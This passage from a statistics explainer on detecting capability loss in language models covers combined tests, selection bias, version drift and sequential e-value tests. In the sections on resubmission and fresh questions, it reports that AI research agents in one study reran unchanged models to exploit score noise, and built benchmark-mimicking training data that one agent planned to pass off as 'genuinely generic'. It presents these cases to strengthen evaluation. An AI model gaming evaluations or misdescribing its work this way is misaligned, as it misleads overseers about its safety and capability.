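b = b₁ + … + bₖ and c = c₁ + … + cₖ

The *max drop test* uses only the largest standardised drop:

z_max = the largest of (bᵢ − cᵢ)/√(bᵢ + cᵢ)

A program estimates the p-value by simulation. It simulates bᵢ + cᵢ fair coin tosses for each benchmark i, records the largest standardised drop across the benchmarks, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the fraction of repeats in which that drop is at least as large as the observed one.

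*Fisher's method* combines the p-values:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₖ)

If there is no loss anywhere and the benchmarks are independent, X follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom.

The researchers simulated 1 to 20 benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 questions each, with a discordance rate of 10%. The pooled test was the most powerful when every benchmark had the same small loss, and the max drop test when only one benchmark had a loss. Fisher's method came between them in both cases. A normal approximation for 20 benchmarks of 5,250 questions each, the average size in the simulation, shows how much the choice matters:

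| True loss | Pooled | Max drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points on all 20 benchmarks | 99% | 45% | 98% |
| 1.6 points on one benchmark, none on the others | 20% | 82% | About 50% |

*Approximate power at the 5% level.*

Safety training may well damage one ability and leave others alone. In the automated alignment research by Chen and colleagues, instruction following fell in all ten runs, while MMLU accuracy held level or rose in eight. Uneven damage of this kind favours the max drop test or Holm's correction, which also identifies which benchmark fell. Unlike the pooled test, both can give different results depending on how the developer groups the questions, since MMLU can count as one benchmark or as 57 subjects. The developer therefore has to fix the grouping and the choice of test before seeing the results.

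### A loss that disappears in the pool

The tests can give different results, as they do for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights. The p-values in this table are recalculated from the counts that Kübler and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | Lost | Gained | Standardised drop | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 79 | 83 | −0.3 | 0.65 |
| GPQA (science) | 17 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.0036 |
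| IFEval (instructions) | 30 | 26 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 303 | 270 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 138 | 163 | −1.4 | 0.93 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 10 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.046 |
| Pooled | 577 | 549 | 0.8 | 0.21 |

GPQA supplies only 21 of the 1,126 disagreements, and MMLU-Pro's net gain of 25 questions more than cancels GPQA's net loss of 13. The pooled test therefore detects no loss, while the other two tests flag the model. Holm's correction flags GPQA, because its p-value of 0.0036 is below the first limit of 0.0083, but doesn't flag MuSR.

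There is some reason to doubt that the GPQA loss is real. The same model with 4-bit weights, a much harsher compression, lost 49 GPQA questions and gained 42, a smaller net loss. The model with the larger loss was also one of 17 altered models in the study, and correcting for several benchmarks within one model does not account for the number of models tested. Testing on more science questions would settle the matter better than combining the same results in another way.

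### Many candidates, one set of questions

A search over training methods can involve far more tests than a set of benchmarks does. For each type of misbehaviour, the AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed between 44 methods (for reward hacking) and 221 (for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear). The evaluator checked every method on the same 700 capability questions.

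A one-sided 5% McNemar test on 200 questions, with a discordance rate of 12%, is a stricter check than theirs. A method that lowers accuracy by 5.3 percentage points still has about a 30% chance of passing it. If attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, in two attempts, 83% in five and 97% in ten. Likewise, among 100 similar methods that do similar damage, about 30 will pass.

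The models that pass also look better than they are. This check passes a model only if its observed drop is below about 4 points. Models that have truly lost 5.3 points and still pass show an average drop of 2.5 points, because the check selects those with lucky results. The winner's measured capability is therefore biased upwards, even though the search ranks methods by safety score and uses capability only as a filter. The bias is worse if more damage tends to raise the safety score. Chen and colleagues make the same point about safety scores, warning that the best of roughly 150 noisy results is biased upwards.

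Their runs on larger models suggest that a search can push its winner towards a limit. The winner on GLM-4-32B barely met the limit on refusing harmless requests, and the winner on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 cleared the same limit by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that measurement noise affects the second result.

### Resubmitting a model in the hope of a better score

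Some agents deliberately tried to exploit the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

These agents used the trick to raise their safety score, but the evaluator also returned a capability verdict, so the same trick could get a harmful method past the capability check. How well it would work depends on where the luck comes from. The MMLU score depends only on which option letter the model rates as most probable, so resubmitting identical weights would barely change it. Retraining with a new seed would change all three scores. Some luck also comes from the choice of questions, which never changed, so a method that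 happened to suit them would keep that advantage in every attempt.

An evaluator can remove most of the incentive by storing one result for each set of weights and averaging a method's results over its seeds instead of keeping the best one.

### A final test on fresh questions

The more general remedy is for the developer to test the chosen model once, after the search is over, on questions that played no part in choosing it. Any luck that helped the model get chosen doesn't carry over to the new questions, so the estimate is unbiased and needs no correction for the number of methods tried.

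Chen and colleagues report a final test of this kind only for safety, using simulated conversations that played no part in any choice. Their unseen benchmark does not count because they used it to help choose among the leading methods. For capability, the 1,119 GSM8K problems their check did not use would give a minimum detectable loss of 2.6 points at a discordance rate of 12%. IFEval, where the losses were concentrated, has only 541 prompts. At most 341 of them were left, enough to detect a loss of about 4.7 points.

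New questions from the same benchmark don't help if the training imitated the benchmark's format. In ten of the flagged attempts, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format. One agent planned to present its formatting exercises as "genuinely generic" rather than as mirrors of IFEval's categories. Such training could raise the IFEval score without improving general instruction following, and only a different test of that ability would reveal this.

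A final test also becomes less reliable when it is reused. Mahadi and colleagues warn that they may have fitted their methods to their 400 exam questions by using the same questions repeatedly during development. If the chosen model fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same fresh questions, the developer is again using test results to select a model. A developer who wants to try up to three finalists, and accept any that passes a non-inferiority test, should run each test at a significance level of 5%/3.

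### Small losses that add up

Successive versions of a model create a different problem, because small losses can accumulate even if each verdict is correct. Five updates that each lower the score by 1.5 points all fall within a 2-point limit, but together they lower it by 7.5 points. Adding questions doesn't help if the developer compares each version only with the one before. With 12,000 questions and a discordance rate of 12%, each of these updates has about a 94% chance of passing, and all five pass about three-quarters of the time.

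Comparing every version with a fixed reference model catches the decline early. The second update brings the total loss to 3 points, which the same limit flags 99.9% of the time at that discordance rate. As the versions drift from the reference, the discordance rate will probably rise and make each comparison noisier, but the accumulated loss is usually much easier to detect than the loss from a single update. On 200 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level flags a 1.5-point loss about 15% of the time at a discordance rate of 12%. It flags a 7.5-point loss about 68% of the time, even if the rate has risen to 25%.

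Comparing each version only with the original model can also miss a loss. If one update raises accuracy by 4 points and the next loses all 4, the model is level with the original and passes. The developer can catch this by also comparing each version with its predecessor, and can use the original to limit the total loss. Keeping the original model as well as its scores is useful because the developer can then test it on new questions under the current settings.

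### Looking at the results as they arrive

Repeatedly checking a single evaluation while it runs also increases the risk of a false alarm. If a developer runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each fifth of the questions and stops as soon as the result is significant, the false alarm rate is about 14%. The observed difference fluctuates as results arrive, so each test is another chance to find a significant difference by luck. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

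One solution, called group sequential testing, is to plan the checks in advance and make each one stricter. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply it to models that process both images and text. They use Pocock's method, which sets the same cutoff at every check. With five checks, a result needs a p-value of about 0.016 instead of 0.05. On records of 206 models from a public leaderboard, stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points reduced the amount of evaluation needed by 80%.

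That saving applies to the score of one model, and a developer comparing two models should use the paired standard error. Arviv and colleagues also suggest stopping when the difference between two models falls within an equivalence margin. To support a claim that capability was kept, the whole adjusted confidence interval has to fall within the margin. As with a fixed threshold, an observed difference within the margin is not enough to support that claim.

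### Tests that allow stopping at any time

*Anytime-valid* tests don't require the number of checks to be planned in advance. Many of them use an *e-value*. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

A simple version works with lost and gained questions. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and, before each disagreement, stakes 40% of the current amount on a loss. A lost question multiplies the money by 1.4 and a gained question multiplies it by 0.6, so

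money = 1.4ᵇ × 0.6ᶜ

If losses and gains are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, because a bettor who reached 20 more often than that and stopped there would come out ahead on average. If the questions come in random order, the developer can check after every question and flag the model if the money reaches 20, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

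With 14 losses and 10 gains, the bettor has 0.67 units left, which is no evidence of a regression. With 25 losses and 5 gains, the bettor has about 350. Because this test allows stopping at any time, it needs nine straight losses to reach 20, whereas an exact test planned for a fixed number of questions needs only five.

The test's ability to detect a regression also depends on the size of the stake. A stake of 40% is best when 70% of disagreements are losses. If 12% of questions produce disagreements, this is a true loss of 4.8 points, and the bettor needs a little over 300 questions on average to reach 20. If only 60% of disagreements are losses, the same stake slowly loses money and the test will probably miss the regression.

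*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) deals with this by averaging the winnings over a range of stakes. Its method decides whether an update has improved a model, made it worse or left its accuracy within a chosen tolerance. It runs four one-sided bets, two against a change within the tolerance and two against a change outside it, and requires winnings of 40 for a 5% error limit. The threshold is 40 rather than 20 because a wrong decision could come from wrongly rejecting either of two true hypotheses.

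The method is designed for tasks that people have to mark. Another language model first predicts the outcome for every question, and the method uses these predictions to choose which answers a person should check. When a prediction is confident, the method checks the question more often the further the true outcome could fall below the prediction. If it skipped such questions, one confident mistake could swing the estimate so far that every stake would have to be tiny. On updates evaluated with MMLU-Pro and with a set of marked question-answering outputs, the method needed fewer human labels than every other method tested. A developer whose benchmark has an answer key can mark answers automatically and use the simpler bet.

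Zhou and colleagues' guarantee covers a single update, however many times the developer checks it. Over 20 harmless updates, a 5% limit on false alarms still allows one on average. The developer can retest a flagged update on fresh questions, and can use the fixed reference model to catch small losses that earlier tests missed.
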